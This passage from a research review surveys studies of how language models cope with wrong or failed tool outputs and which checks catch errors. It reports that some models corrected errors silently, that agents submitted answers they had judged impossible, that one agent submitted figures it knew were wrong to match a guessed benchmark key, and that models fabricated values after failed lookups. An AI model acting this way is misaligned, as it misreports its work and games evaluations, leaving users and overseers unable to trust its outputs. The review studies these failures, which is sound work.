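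Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, gave a faulty calculator to eight models, including two of these stronger ones. Each model worked through 500 school word problems twice, with 15% of the calculator's results altered at random. Altered whole numbers were off by 1 or 2 or had two neighbouring digits swapped, and other altered numbers were off by 5%. The table counts wrong results only when the record shows whether the model used the wrong value.

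| Model | Wrong results used | Accuracy if the first result was right | Accuracy if the first result was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16 of 602 (3%) | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31 of 387 (8%) | 91.6% | 82.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 of 460 (9%) | 94.6% | 88.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 of 385 (11%) | 93.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100 of 159 (63%) | 77.4% | 23.6% |

GPT-OSS-120B used 8% of the wrong results here, compared with 58% in the test by Yang and colleagues. The arithmetic here was easier, and repeating a calculation helped because each call had a separate 15% chance of returning a wrong result. GPT-OSS-120B repeated the calculation after about two thirds of the wrong results.

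When the calculator returned a wrong number, Claude Opus 4.8 replaced it with a different value in about 57% of cases, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error. In one case, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3, and the model continued with 6. The final answer was right, but a user who read only that answer would not have learned that the calculator was broken. The percentage is approximate because software searched for mentions of the error by keyword, and human reviewers found that it missed some and counted other text by mistake.

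Five of the models, but neither Claude model, also did a chemistry task with the same calculator. They had to look up energies such as −46.2465 electronvolts and calculate the differences between them. They used 63.1% of the calculator's wrong results, up from 10.8% on the school problems, and never repeated a faulty calculation. GPT-OSS-120B used all 62 wrong results. The errors in the chemistry task were mostly 5% shifts, instead of the small changes to whole numbers in the school problems, so the exact size of the increase means little.

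Adeniji and colleagues explain the difference by saying that models can't redo the chemistry calculations on their own. This may be too generous to the models, since many of the calculations were subtractions of numbers with about six digits, which a model like GPT-OSS-120B can often do if it writes out the steps. But the models could not check the energies themselves, and they used 97% of the wrong ones.

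Smaller tests also show that strong models are vulnerable. In *When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026), altering one tool result in each of 31 easy problems lowered Claude Sonnet 5's accuracy from 100% to 81.5% when nothing in the set-up prompted it to check its work. None of these experiments tested a frontier model with a tool that gave wrong results without warning on calculations that are hard to do without a tool, such as logarithms or long products. None included the newest flagship models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4.

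### Error messages and plausible values

Models respond much more reliably to a tool failure when the tool returns an error message. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with the tools of six models in 1,920 runs of everyday computer tasks, such as booking travel, trading shares and managing files. Some faults produced an error message because the tool timed out, disappeared, or rejected the name of an input. In another type of fault, the tool returned a believable but wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

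| What the tool returned | Runs in which the model treated it as a problem |
|---|---|
| An error message | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct result | 26.8% |

As the last row shows, models reported a problem in about a quarter of the cases where nothing was wrong, so the wrong value added only 32 percentage points to the rate in the second row. The type of error message made almost no difference, with all three types between 91% and 92%. Kraishan concludes that models react to the presence of an error message and pay less attention to whether the content makes sense, such as whether a fuel level exceeds the tank's capacity.

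Another language model judged whether the tested model noticed the wrong number in each run, based on what the tested model wrote next. The judging model agreed with a human reader 86% of the time. A model that corrected a value without saying so, as Claude Opus 4.8 often did with the calculator, would count as not having noticed the error.

This may help explain why reasoning had seemingly conflicting effects in the two tests. In the calculation test, reasoning made both Qwen3 models less likely to adopt smaller errors. In Kraishan's test, a Qwen3 reasoning model reported problems 16.6 percentage points less often than its non-reasoning counterpart. Both results could be true if reasoning models correct more errors without mentioning them. But the tasks were also very different, and reasoning did not improve the final outcome of Kraishan's tasks.

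An instruction to check briefly whether each result was as expected made no difference either. Two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed 60.6% of the plausible wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. A similar sentence helped a great deal in the 2024 calculator test, but the model had only one number to check in that test and was in the middle of a long task in this one. The instructions that worked in the calculation test were also more specific about what to compare or recalculate.

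Silent correction is common in other kinds of tasks too. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (Mittal, 2026) took successful attempts at factual questions, replaced one important tool result, and let the model continue with working tools. It covered 3,175 such runs with three models. The models still reached the right answer in 87.5% of the judged runs, and in 54.8% they did so without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. They often noticed missing or irrelevant evidence but usually missed wrong evidence that was fluently written. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

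These recovery rates are much higher than those in Yang and colleagues' calculation test, and the test design probably explains much of the difference. Only one result was wrong, so later searches could return the correct information, whereas repeated calls to a calculator with a persistent fault would not.

### Distrust of a tool that is right

Models also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct results. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, used a language model to examine more than 32,000 solutions to mathematics problems that small open models (4 to 32 billion parameters) had written with the help of code. In 40% to 60% of the wrong solutions, the model's reasoning contradicted the result of its code, and in more than half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

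One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The squared distance to a point on the curve is

x² + (x²/2 − 9)²

Writing u for x² turns this into u²/4 − 8u + 81, which is smallest when u = 16. The answer is 64 − 128 + 81 = 17. The code returned 17, but the model had reached 18 by its own reasoning and gave that as its answer. (The value 18 is the squared distance to the points where the curve crosses the horizontal axis, which are close to the nearest points but not quite as near.)

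Xu and colleagues call this failure "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the wrong answers from each of the four models they analysed, on each of four problem sets. Because this figure counts only wrong answers, it doesn't show that ignoring the tool was a bad policy overall. A model is right to dismiss a result when the code runs without errors but computes the wrong thing.

According to *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025), the two kinds of mistake have a common source. A model's readiness to revise its answer in response to a tool can help it correct a weakly supported belief, but can also lead it to overwrite a correct answer that it had good reason to keep. Making a model trust tools more, or less, across the board would therefore trade one kind of mistake for the other.

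To make trust more selective, Xu and colleagues used the model's confidence in its own code. For each token of the code, they took the highest probability that the model assigned to any token at that point, and they combined these probabilities into a geometric mean:

C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_n)^(1/n)

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 give a C of 0.74. One low-probability token lowers C more than it would lower an ordinary average. If C was above a chosen threshold, the software inserted a message telling the model to trust the result and answer. If C was below the threshold, the message told the model to reconsider its reasoning and code. Average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

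This method addresses errors in the model's code but not faulty tools. A model can assign full confidence to a correct line of Python and still receive 8.456 for the logarithm of 637.1. It would then receive an inserted instruction to trust the wrong number.

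## Do models notice when a result is physically impossible?

When Davis and Aaronson gave GPT-4 the pendulum problem in 2023, it answered 1.35 metres with Wolfram Alpha and 10.7 centimetres with Code Interpreter. The correct distance from the bob's starting point to where it lands is 2.36 metres, and both answers are physically impossible. The bob started 1.19 metres above the floor, so it can't land 10.7 centimetres from its starting point. Ruling out 1.35 metres takes more geometry. When the bob is cut loose, it has already moved 1.19 metres sideways and is still moving away, so the distance must be more than 1.68 metres. Sending the bob off downward instead of upward gives 2.27 metres, which passes both tests, so only a new calculation would expose that error.

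A simple rule can exclude some wrong results without a full recalculation. If a database gives the melting point of gold as −300 °C, a model can reject the value if it knows that nothing can be colder than −273.15 °C. If the database gives 1,034 °C instead of 1,064 °C, the model has to remember the right value or look it up elsewhere, because a metal could well melt at 1,034 °C.

### Five ways to rule out an answer

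GPT-4 gave all the answers in this table during the 2023 test. Each breaks a different kind of rule.

| Check | Rule | GPT-4's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | A million times a number of square kilometres is a number of square metres | A triangle between three cities has an area of 1.16 × 10^14 square kilometres |
| Sign | Positive charges repel each other | Two atomic nuclei accelerate towards each other |
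| Bounds | A flat disc has the smallest area of any surface with the same edge | The part of the globe inside a circle has 0.578 times the area of the flat disc |
| Conservation | Chemical reactions don't create atoms | Burning graphite in a closed cylinder produces 24.0 moles of carbon monoxide and 15.3 of carbon dioxide |
| Limiting cases | Seeing less of the Earth's curvature takes less height | An aircraft must climb to 66,728 kilometres to see 10 degrees of curvature |

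Some of these answers fail more than one check. The triangle's reported area is about 227,000 times the surface area of the Earth, so anyone who roughly knows the planet's size could reject it. GPT-4's program had the area in square kilometres, multiplied it by a million, and still labelled the result in square kilometres.

Checking conservation takes more work because it requires the starting amounts as well as the answer. The two gases would contain 24.0 + 2 × 15.3 = 54.6 moles of oxygen atoms, but the air in the cylinder held only about 27.2. They would also contain slightly more carbon than the graphite did. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 made the opposite mistake on the same problem. Its solution started with 37.8 moles of carbon but ended with 10.5 moles of graphite and 13.6 of carbon monoxide, so more than a third of the carbon was missing.

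A limiting case tests a formula instead of a number. For the height h at which an observer sees an angle θ of the Earth's curvature, GPT-4 used

h = r / sin(θ/2) − r

where r is the Earth's radius. As θ shrinks towards zero, this height grows without limit, so someone who wanted to see no curvature at all would have to be infinitely far away. The correct formula, h = r / cos θ − r, gives a height of zero in that case and 98 kilometres for 10 degrees.

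### What GPT-4 noticed in 2023

GPT-4 most clearly noticed an impossible result in the problem about a salt molecule with the kinetic energy of a moving piece of zinc. With both plug-ins, it got −87,665.67 for 1 − v/c, which implies a speed far greater than that of light. With Wolfram Alpha, it reported this number without comment. With Code Interpreter, it wrote that such a speed was "not physically possible", but also that the result seemed correct for the values given. It then asked the user to check the problem for a mistake, although the error came from its own choice of the non-relativistic formula.

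On another problem, GPT-4 noticed an impossible result but responded to it wrongly. Aaronson and Davis asked how much antimatter it would take to send a spacecraft with the mass of the International Space Station to the star Proxima Centauri in one year of the crew's time. GPT-4 asked Wolfram Alpha for the force needed to change the craft's speed by twice the speed of light. Wolfram Alpha returned a complex number (one involving the square root of −1), which can't be the size of a force. GPT-4 correctly attributed this to the speed, but lowered the change only to 1.98 times the speed of light. It got another complex number and concluded that the trip could not be made in a year. At about 97% of the speed of light, the trip would take the crew a year, because time passes more slowly for them than for people on Earth.

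With Code Interpreter, GPT-4 got a negative speed for the same problem. It apologised, rearranged the equation and got the same speed with a positive sign. The amount of antimatter stayed at exactly 676,200 kilograms, because the energy depends on the square of the speed. GPT-4 did not correct its real mistake, which was to assume that the craft would cover 4.22 light years in 4.22 years of Earth time. Only light can do that, and GPT-4 had calculated that the craft would travel at 97% of the speed of light. The answer was about 4% too low.

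GPT-4 did not notice that its result was impossible in the problem about a straight tunnel from New York to Tel Aviv. Its program used a formula for distance over the Earth's surface but labelled the result, 9,115 kilometres, as the straight-line distance. GPT-4 compared this with a flight distance of 9,100 kilometres, called it surprising that the tunnel was longer, and attributed the difference to the Earth's slightly flattened shape. But a straight line is the shortest route between two points, whatever the Earth's shape. The two figures were different estimates of the surface route.

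GPT-4 did reject impossible values when that was a routine part of the solution. In the problem about the high jumper on an asteroid, Wolfram Alpha returned radii of −5,405, 0 and 5,405 metres. GPT-4 discarded the first two as physically meaningless and gave a diameter of 10.8 kilometres, which the testers accepted. Discarding negative lengths is common in textbook solutions, so GPT-4 had probably seen this step often in training.

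GPT-4 also called a possible orbit contradictory. The problem describes a satellite that passes over both poles and takes exactly as long to orbit as the Earth takes to rotate. GPT-4 treated every orbit with that period as the special case in which a satellite stays above one point on the equator.

These cases show several ways a check can go wrong, but not how often each happens, because Davis and Aaronson chose excerpts they found interesting.

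### Agents that disregard their own checks

There is little direct evidence about newer models. Most experiments with faulty tools insert plausible errors, such as a price that is 20% too high, and few measure impossible results separately. The closest comparison is a test by Yang and colleagues that altered code output, in which models adopted far fewer errors when the sign was reversed. A reversed sign often makes a result impossible, but the test used plain arithmetic, where no physical laws apply.

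*Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as agents on 1,078 chemical research tasks. The models had 75 specialised tools, including programs that calculate the energies of molecules. None of the models was a flagship from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The best, GLM-5.3, earned 54.5% of the available credit.

For a few of the design tasks, no molecule could meet all the requirements. The correct response was to submit "null", but the agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts. In some of these attempts, the agent had already concluded that a requirement could not be met but submitted a molecule anyway. The sample is small, since the 98 attempts correspond to 14 models and seven tasks, although the paper's description of its data lists nine such tasks.

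Agents also disregard contradictions that their tools find. In one task, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had to identify a compound from measurements and its known molecular formula, which gives the number of atoms of each element. A tool reported that the model's leading candidate had a different formula, which rules it out. The model still ranked it first, as the most plausible real compound, and ranked a candidate with the right formula second.

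GLM-5.3-Flash corrected an impossible result but then submitted the uncorrected version. Its task was to measure how far a small molecule moved relative to a protein during a simulation, and it first calculated a movement of up to 2.27 nanometres. The model checked the protein and found neighbouring links in its chain more than 14 nanometres apart, when about 0.4 is normal. In simulations like this, anything that leaves one side of the simulated box commonly reappears on the opposite side, so a protein can look split in two. After the model put the protein back together, the movement was at most 0.23 nanometres, which was correct. But it guessed that the benchmark's reference answer might not include this correction, submitted the original figures, and scored zero.

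In another simulation task, a program crash seems to have prompted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to correct a wrong box size. A conversion tool had given it a simulation box about 65 nanometres wide instead of 6.5. One program accepted the box, and the model divided the dimensions by ten only after the next program ran out of memory. This fits Kraishan's finding that models respond much more reliably to error messages than to wrong values.

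Checks for impossible values would catch only some of the numerical errors in *Crucible*. In its simulation tasks, about 78% of failures were values outside the permitted tolerance, and for most models more than half of those were within twice the tolerance. For reaction energies, the tolerance is 1 kilocalorie per mole, and an answer that is off by 1.5 will rarely be physically impossible.

### A negative barrier can be correct

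In one example in *Crucible*, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning calculated a reaction barrier of −14.0 kilocalories per mole, which looks physically impossible. A barrier is usually pictured as a hill that the reacting molecules have to climb, and a hill can't have a negative height.

Liu and colleagues count the model's choice of basis set as the error, not the sign. A basis set is the collection of mathematical functions the program uses to describe the electrons. One of the reactants was a negative ion, which holds its extra electron loosely. Describing that electron well requires diffuse functions, which extend far from the nucleus, and the chosen set had none. All six calculations still finished normally.

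Some reaction barriers are negative because chemists measure a barrier as the energy at the highest point of the reaction path minus the energy of the reactants when they are far apart. In a gas, an ion and a molecule attract each other as they approach, so their energy falls before it starts to rise. The energy at the highest point can then be lower than that of the separated reactants.

A similar reaction in the benchmark, between a hydroxide ion and fluoromethane, has a reference value of −2.7 kilocalories per mole. DeepSeek-V4-Pro calculated −12.7 and flagged the minus sign as a possible error, then correctly concluded that attraction between the reactants could explain a negative value. The result was still off by 10, five times the tolerance, because the model had also left out the diffuse functions. It identified this omission only after using up its computing time, and submitted −12.7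 anyway.

A rule that barriers must be positive would have rejected both the correct answer and the wrong one. A model can use the sign as a check only if it accounts for what the energy is measured from, and even then the sign can't distinguish −2.7 from −12.7.

### Records that can't both be true

Two pieces of information can each look reasonable and still contradict each other. For example, location records might show a pedestrian at one address and, ten minutes later, at a second address 7 kilometres away. The pedestrian would have had to average 42 kilometres per hour, which nobody can keep up on foot for ten minutes. To notice this, a model has to calculate the speed without being asked to.

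Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, tested whether agents stop when they meet a problem of this general kind. They wrote software that generated 263 pairs of office-style tasks. The agent should do what the user asks in one version, but the other contains a single change that makes going ahead wrong, so the agent should refuse or ask a question. In one pair, the agent has to confirm that a document is the approved 2024 draft, but the document's own data give the year as 2024 and a registry gives 2025.

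An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both versions correctly, so always acting or always refusing would score zero. The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight kinds of problem. The average score on it was 28%, and the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 40%.

Some problems came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the cases where an agent failed to stop for one of these, the decisive information had already appeared in a tool's output, so most of these failures did not happen because the agent had overlooked a file or skipped a search. Liu and colleagues also found that skill at completing tasks did not carry over to stopping. On average, models handled 80.6% of the ordinary versions correctly and 59.1% of the altered ones.

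The scores don't isolate physical contradictions, which may be easier or harder to notice than a mismatch between two dates. Each model also tried each task only once, and GPT-5.4, which judged the written responses, was one of the models tested.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Polat and colleagues, who audited the physical constants, also ran a larger study that tested the same four models on 528 questions about chemistry and materials. Their software picked out factual claims in a model's answer, such as a molecular formula, and checked them against databases and simple rules. When a claim failed, the software gave the model the reference value and asked again. This cut the share of wrong molecular formulas from 22% to 4%.

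They conclude that detection is the bottleneck. Once the software had flagged an error, the model corrected it 80% to 97% of the time, depending on the type of claim. The share of errors that the software flagged varied much more, from 19% to 94%. If false alarms do no harm, the error rate after correction is

e₁ = e₀ × (1 − d × r)

where e₀ is the original error rate, d is the share of errors detected and r is the share of detected errors repaired. For molecular formulas, this gives 0.22 × (1 − 0.82 × 0.97), or 4.5%, close to the observed 4%. Perfect repair would lower the result only to 4.0%, while perfect detection would lower it to 0.7%.

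"Detection" here means that the checking software, not the model, found the error. The errors were not necessarily impossible values, since a wrong formula for a drug may be a valid formula for another molecule. Of the claims it could check, the software settled about 41% with rules about how formulas and structures are written, 49% by looking up a substance's identity, and 10% from tables of properties.

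The study also found that models were poor at finding their own errors. When asked to criticise and revise their answers without tools, they did not improve noticeably on any type of claim. For formation energy, the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms from its elements, the error rate rose from 31% to 38%. The models corrected 35 wrong answers but made 55 right ones wrong.

Flagging a value as doubtful was not enough to fix it either. For formation energies, a second alarm went off when a model gave different values on repeated attempts. Adding it raised detection from 19% to about 95% where the software could read the values, but the final error rate did not improve. The alarm supplied no reference value, and fewer than half of the flagged answers were right after the model tried again. It also went off for 94% of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values.

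Even a check against a trusted database can raise false alarms. The software flagged 116 values for the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current through a solid. Of these, 107 were correct laboratory measurements. They disagreed with the database because its values were calculated with a method known to underestimate band gaps by one or two electronvolts.

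## Which checks make a calculated answer more trustworthy?

One of Davis and Aaronson's problems from 2023 is to calculate how large an asteroid looks in the sky. The answer is about 4.35 × 10^-12 steradians, which almost nobody can judge at a glance. Four ordinary checks can test it, and each catches different mistakes.

### Checking one answer by hand

The asteroid is 500 kilometres across and orbits the Sun at 2.4 astronomical units. It is in opposition, so the Earth lies directly between it and the Sun, and the Earth is at its closest to the Sun, 1.471 × 10^8 kilometres away. The question asks for the solid angle, which measures how much of the sky an object covers. *Lectures on Astronomy, Astrophysics, and Cosmology* (2007) defines it as an area on a sphere divided by the square of the sphere's radius, so the whole sky measures 4π steradians, or about 12.57. A narrow cone whose side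 makes an angle of θ radians with its axis covers about πθ² steradians.

distance = 2.4 × 1.496 × 10^8 − 1.471 × 10^8 ≈ 2.12 × 10^8 km

θ = 250 / (2.12 × 10^8) ≈ 1.18 × 10^-6 radians

solid angle = πθ² ≈ 4.37 × 10^-12 steradians

The published answer is 4.35 × 10^-12 because Davis and Aaronson's code uses 1.498 × 10^8 kilometres for the astronomical unit instead of 1.496 × 10^8. The difference is less than half a percent, well within their usual tolerance. GPT-4 solved the problem with Code Interpreter but set it up incorrectly with Wolfram Alpha.

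Checking the units can catch a mix of kilometres and metres. Here the radius and the distance are both in kilometres, so the units cancel and leave a pure number, as a solid angle should be. But radians are also pure numbers, so this check won't show whether someone forgot to square θ.

**Bounds.** The answer has to be positive and can't exceed 12.57 steradians. The Moon gives a much tighter limit, because it covers about 6.4 × 10^-5 steradians and the asteroid is both smaller and farther away. The tighter limit would catch a missing exponent, because 4.37 is less than 12.57 but about 70,000 times the Moon's value.

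In a hand estimate, the asteroid is about 2.4 − 1 = 1.4 astronomical units away, or 2.1 × 10^8 kilometres. Dividing 250 by that distance gives about 1.2 × 10^-6. Squaring this gives 1.44 × 10^-12, and tripling that gives 4.3 × 10^-12. The close match is partly luck. An estimate this rough could easily be 20% off, so it can't reveal errors smaller than that.

**Independent recomputation.** This starts again from the question, with different units and a different formula. In astronomical units, the distance is 2.4 − 0.983 = 1.417 and the asteroid's radius is 1.671 × 10^-6, so θ is again 1.18 × 10^-6. The exact formula for a cone is

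solid angle = 2π(1 − cos θ)

which also gives 4.37 × 10^-12. The subtraction cancels most of the digits, but double precision leaves about four good ones. A program that kept only seven digits would return zero, which fails the bounds check.

The table shows how these checks would deal with eight planted errors.

| Planted error | Answer | Units | Bounds | Estimate | Recomputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
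| Distance in metres, radius in kilometres | 4.37 × 10^-18 | caught | missed | caught | caught |
| Exponent dropped | 4.37 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| Diameter used as the radius | 1.75 × 10^-11 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| θ not squared | 3.7 × 10^-6 | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| Distance typed as 2.21 × 10^8 | 4.02 × 10^-12 | missed | missed | missed | caught |
| Tool multiplies its result by 1.2 | 5.2 × 10^-12 | missed | missed | doubtful | caught with another tool |
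| Asteroid placed beyond the Sun | 7.7 × 10^-13 | missed | missed | caught if read correctly | caught if read correctly |
| Source gives the diameter as 400 km | 2.8 × 10^-12 | missed | missed | missed | missed |

Recalculating the answer catches the most errors but takes about as much work as the original calculation. A second program can do the arithmetic quickly, but it will repeat the mistake if the model again places the asteroid beyond the Sun. A second model may also repeat it, since different models often fail on the same questions. Only another source for the diameter would expose the last error. Checking units and bounds takes seconds and will almost never reject a correct answer if the bounds are right.

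### A compulsory second look

Models can run checks like these themselves, but they often don't. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi altered one tool result in each of 31 mathematics problems and tested two Claude models under four arrangements. In the first, nothing prompted the model to check. In the second, software intercepted the model's first answer, told it to check its reasoning, tool use and result, and made it submit an answer again. In the other two, the model could call a checker but didn't have to. One checker was a fresh copy of the model that was given only the problem and the doubtful result, and the other was a tool that tested the result by a different operation, such as putting a root back into its equation.

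| Right answers with an altered result | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Compulsory second look | 100% | 100% |
| Optional fresh copy | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional different operation | 79.3% | 84.6% |

The optional checkers helped little because the models seldom used them. The two models called a checker in only 26 of 109 runs, and they got 25 of those 26 right. Across all 109 runs, they got 76 of 78 answers right when they made any kind of check, including repeating a calculation, and 12 of 31 when they made none. Checking may not have caused the whole difference, because a model may check mainly when a result already looks odd.

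Some of the errors were easy to notice. When a tool returned only 8 as the solution of x² − 11x + 24 = 0, Haiku noted that quadratic equations typically have two solutions, factored the expression and also found 3. When a tool gave 88/5 for 2x² − 2 at x = 3, Sonnet worked out 16 in its text, then repeated the request and got 16 from the tool.

When the tool worked, the second look led each model to wrongly flag a correct result in one of 31 runs (3.2%), though its final answer was still right. If a tool were wrong once in a thousand calculations, a false-alarm rate of 3.2% would produce about 32 false alarms for every real error. One case in 31 is too few to estimate the rate precisely, but it shows why an alarm should lead to another check rather than automatic rejection.

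The perfect scores probably overstate what a second look can do. They come from only 28 runs with Haiku and 27 with Sonnet, so the true rates could be about 87% or 88%. The problems were also easy enough to work out without a tool. The fault affected only one call, so in 11 of the 55 runs with a required second look, the model got the correct value by repeating the same request. In the overreliance study by Yang and colleagues, where the fault persisted, instructions to compare or verify results reduced how often models adopted the faulty results by only about a quarter.

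### Going back to the data

A check works only if the agent doing it has access to correct information. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, tested this with agents that answer questions about small tables of sales, stock or clinical data. They altered the tool's output but left the table unchanged, so an agent could always look at the original rows. In one example, Store B had the highest revenue, $450,000, but the altered output listed that amount under Store A. Checking whether $450,000 is reasonable would not reveal the error, because the figure is correct and only the store name is wrong.

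The altered results lowered success on 118 tasks by 26 to 39 percentage points across three agent frameworks running a GPT model. Tao and Yin then compared ways of checking with Claude Haiku 4.5.

| Method | Success with an altered result | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Second attempt from scratch | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
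| The same, with a checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The checklist covered items such as units, filters, denominators and whether each value was matched to the right name. Using it worked no better than starting again without any instruction to check. One likely reason is that the software altered only one result per task, so the model could get unaltered data on its second attempt whether or not it was looking for errors.

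The 90% score for plain verification may be too low. When two people marked answers to 20 of the tasks, they judged all the verified answers correct, while the automatic scorer had accepted only 80% of them. A fresh attempt and an instructed check may therefore be about equally good.

Another experiment, with 24 tasks on three public tables, varied the data that the second attempt received. When the data were correct, 48 of 48 fresh attempts (two per task) and 47 of 48 reviews of the first answer succeeded. When the software again altered every relevant entry, no fresh attempt or review succeeded. In a set of 1,572 runs where later results could also be wrong, Tao and Yin found 101 cases in which an agent checked and still gave the altered answer. In 78 of these, every relevant check had returned altered data.

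Repeating a request protects well against a temporary fault but poorly against a persistent one. For a table, a better check is to recalculate the total from the original rows, though this also fails if the rows come through the same faulty software.

### Making the model report a failed lookup

Some tool failures leave the model with nothing to recalculate. If a bank's system returns "#Zx!!" as an account balance, the only honest answer is that the lookup failed. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on 688 requests where the tool result was unusable, for example because it was empty, garbled, out of date or cut short. They counted a response as dishonest if it stated a value that the result could not support, or invented a rule to explain why it withheld one.

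With an ordinary instruction to base answers on the tool's output, 14.10% of responses were dishonest. The rate was zero when the tool reported an error and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the value.

Sethi and colleagues then required the model to write one line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The instruction listed what counts as a failure, such as an empty result or unreadable text. The dishonest share fell to 0.87%, with 92 responses improving and one getting worse. Instructions that only told the model to verify the result left the dishonest share at 4.5% to 6.5%. The researchers think the line worked better because it gave the model something specific to write instead of an answer.

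The line also adds almost no overhead and lets other software react to a failure. When the model wrote "FAILED", the response was an honest report at least 99.7% of the time. When it left the line out, it made up or passed on an unsupported value in nearly half of cases, so a missing line is a reason to reject the answer. The effect was weaker when the researchers added the line to the instructions of existing agent frameworks. In one of them, CrewAI, the share of dishonest responses fell from 28.3% to 6.1%.

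A status line doesn't check whether a number is right. All the failures in this test involved missing, outdated or visibly damaged values. If a model receives 8.456 for a logarithm that should be 7.047, the value looks usable, and the model may well write "OK". Because the test included no valid results, it also can't show how often the status line leads a model to reject good data.

Sethi and colleagues also suggest turning a tool's silent failures into error messages before they reach the model. Ordinary code can do this when a field is empty or contains text instead of a number. It could also reject a negative mass or a probability above 1, if someone has written those rules.

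### Testing a simulation against physical laws

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) applies this approach to materials simulations. Language models turn a written request into input for MOOSE, an existing simulation program, and a final stage called the Skeptic tests the finished run against physical laws.

One kind of simulation follows the tiny crystals, or grains, that make up a piece of copper. When the metal is hot, large grains grow and small ones disappear. The Skeptic checks that the run reached its end, that it started with the requested number of grains, and that this number never rose. It also checks a growth law for two-dimensional simulations:

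1/N(t) − 1/N₀ = k·t

Here N₀ is the starting number of grains, N(t) is the number at time t, and k is a growth rate. If the law holds, a graph of 1/N against time is a straight line that slopes upward. The Skeptic accepts the run if k is positive and the line fits with an R² of at least 0.90.

The system wrote readable input for all 25 of its test tasks. Of these, 19 ran to the end with a falling grain count, and 15 passed every test. This matched the benchmark's scoring exactly, but it is weak confirmation because both used the same R² threshold and required k to be positive.

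The threshold can reject sound simulations. In a separate comparison with 15 starting grains at 450 kelvins, the system's run and one written by an expert both ended with 13 grains. Their R² values were 0.749 and 0.750, so the threshold would have rejected both. With so few grains, the count falls in a couple of abrupt steps, which a straight line fits poorly.

Checking against the growth law can also miss wrong inputs. In four tasks, a fault made the system use placeholder material values instead of those for copper. Three of these runs still fitted the law well enough to pass, because a straight line shows that grains disappear in the expected pattern, but not that the growth rate is right for copper. The three runs failed overall because they did not finish.

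Conservation laws provide a stricter check. In a simulation of an iron-chromium mixture separating into two phases, the Skeptic requires the total chromium to stay constant to within one part in 100,000. It drifted by 0.63 parts in 100,000. The total energy also fell overall, and the chromium content of the two phases ended within about 0.3 percentage points of the expected values.

Manna and colleagues' main numerical result is a consistency check. They gave the simulations an activation energy of 0.230 electronvolts, which determines how strongly heat speeds up grain growth, and recovered 0.228 from 1,000 runs. This is good evidence that the system carried the number correctly through all its steps, but the check would not catch a wrong value entered at the start.

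### Leaving the calculations to fixed code

Checks at the end can only reject a bad result. Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026), in *Reliability by Architecture*, also gave a language model fewer chances to make mistakes when preparing simulations of carbon dioxide stored underground. The model reads the request and drafts part of the input. Fixed code converts units, calculates starting pressures from the fluid's properties, sets the well controls, and compares the finished input with the request.

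They added these parts one at a time and made 20 attempts with each version, using Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Version | Input in a valid format | Simulation accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With documentation and examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that repairs the structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| With code that also calculates the physical set-up | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

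Documentation fixed the format, but every input still failed the requirements until code calculated the starting conditions and well controls. The result covers only two problems, both of which the researchers had used while developing the code. The system may do much worse on a problem nobody has written the rules for.

One error from the system's development shows what a physical law can't catch. The request was to inject 2 kilograms of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days and then stop. The model's input set the rate at 5 or 10 kilograms per second and never stopped. The mass-balance check passed, because the amount stored underground matched the amount that the simulation had injected. Only a comparison with the request exposes this mistake. At 2 kilograms per second, the total should be

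2 × 1,460 × 86,400 = 252,288,000 kg

and it should stay there after injection ends. The researchers added checks for both, and five new runs passed them.

They also planted seven errors in a valid input and switched off the checks that normally come before a run. Four errors stopped the simulator, and the physics checks caught a fifth. The other two runs finished and passed. One had a negative density for solid rock, which the final check missed because it looked only at the density of the fluid. The other gave the sealing layer of rock the same permeability as the storage layer, so it was no longer a seal. No rock has a negative density, so a check of the input rejects that value. The permeability was a possible value in the wrong layer, and finding that error requires comparing each layer with the request.

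A simulation can also pass the physics checks and still be inaccurate. In another test, Taverniers and colleagues made the first time step a thousand times longer and turned off part of the solver's error control. The run passed every physics check, but its results differed from the original by up to 8.6%, above the 1% limit for reproducing them. None of these checks can establish that the requested scenario is the one that matters at a real storage site, or that its assumptions about the rock are true. The researchers leave those judgments to experts.

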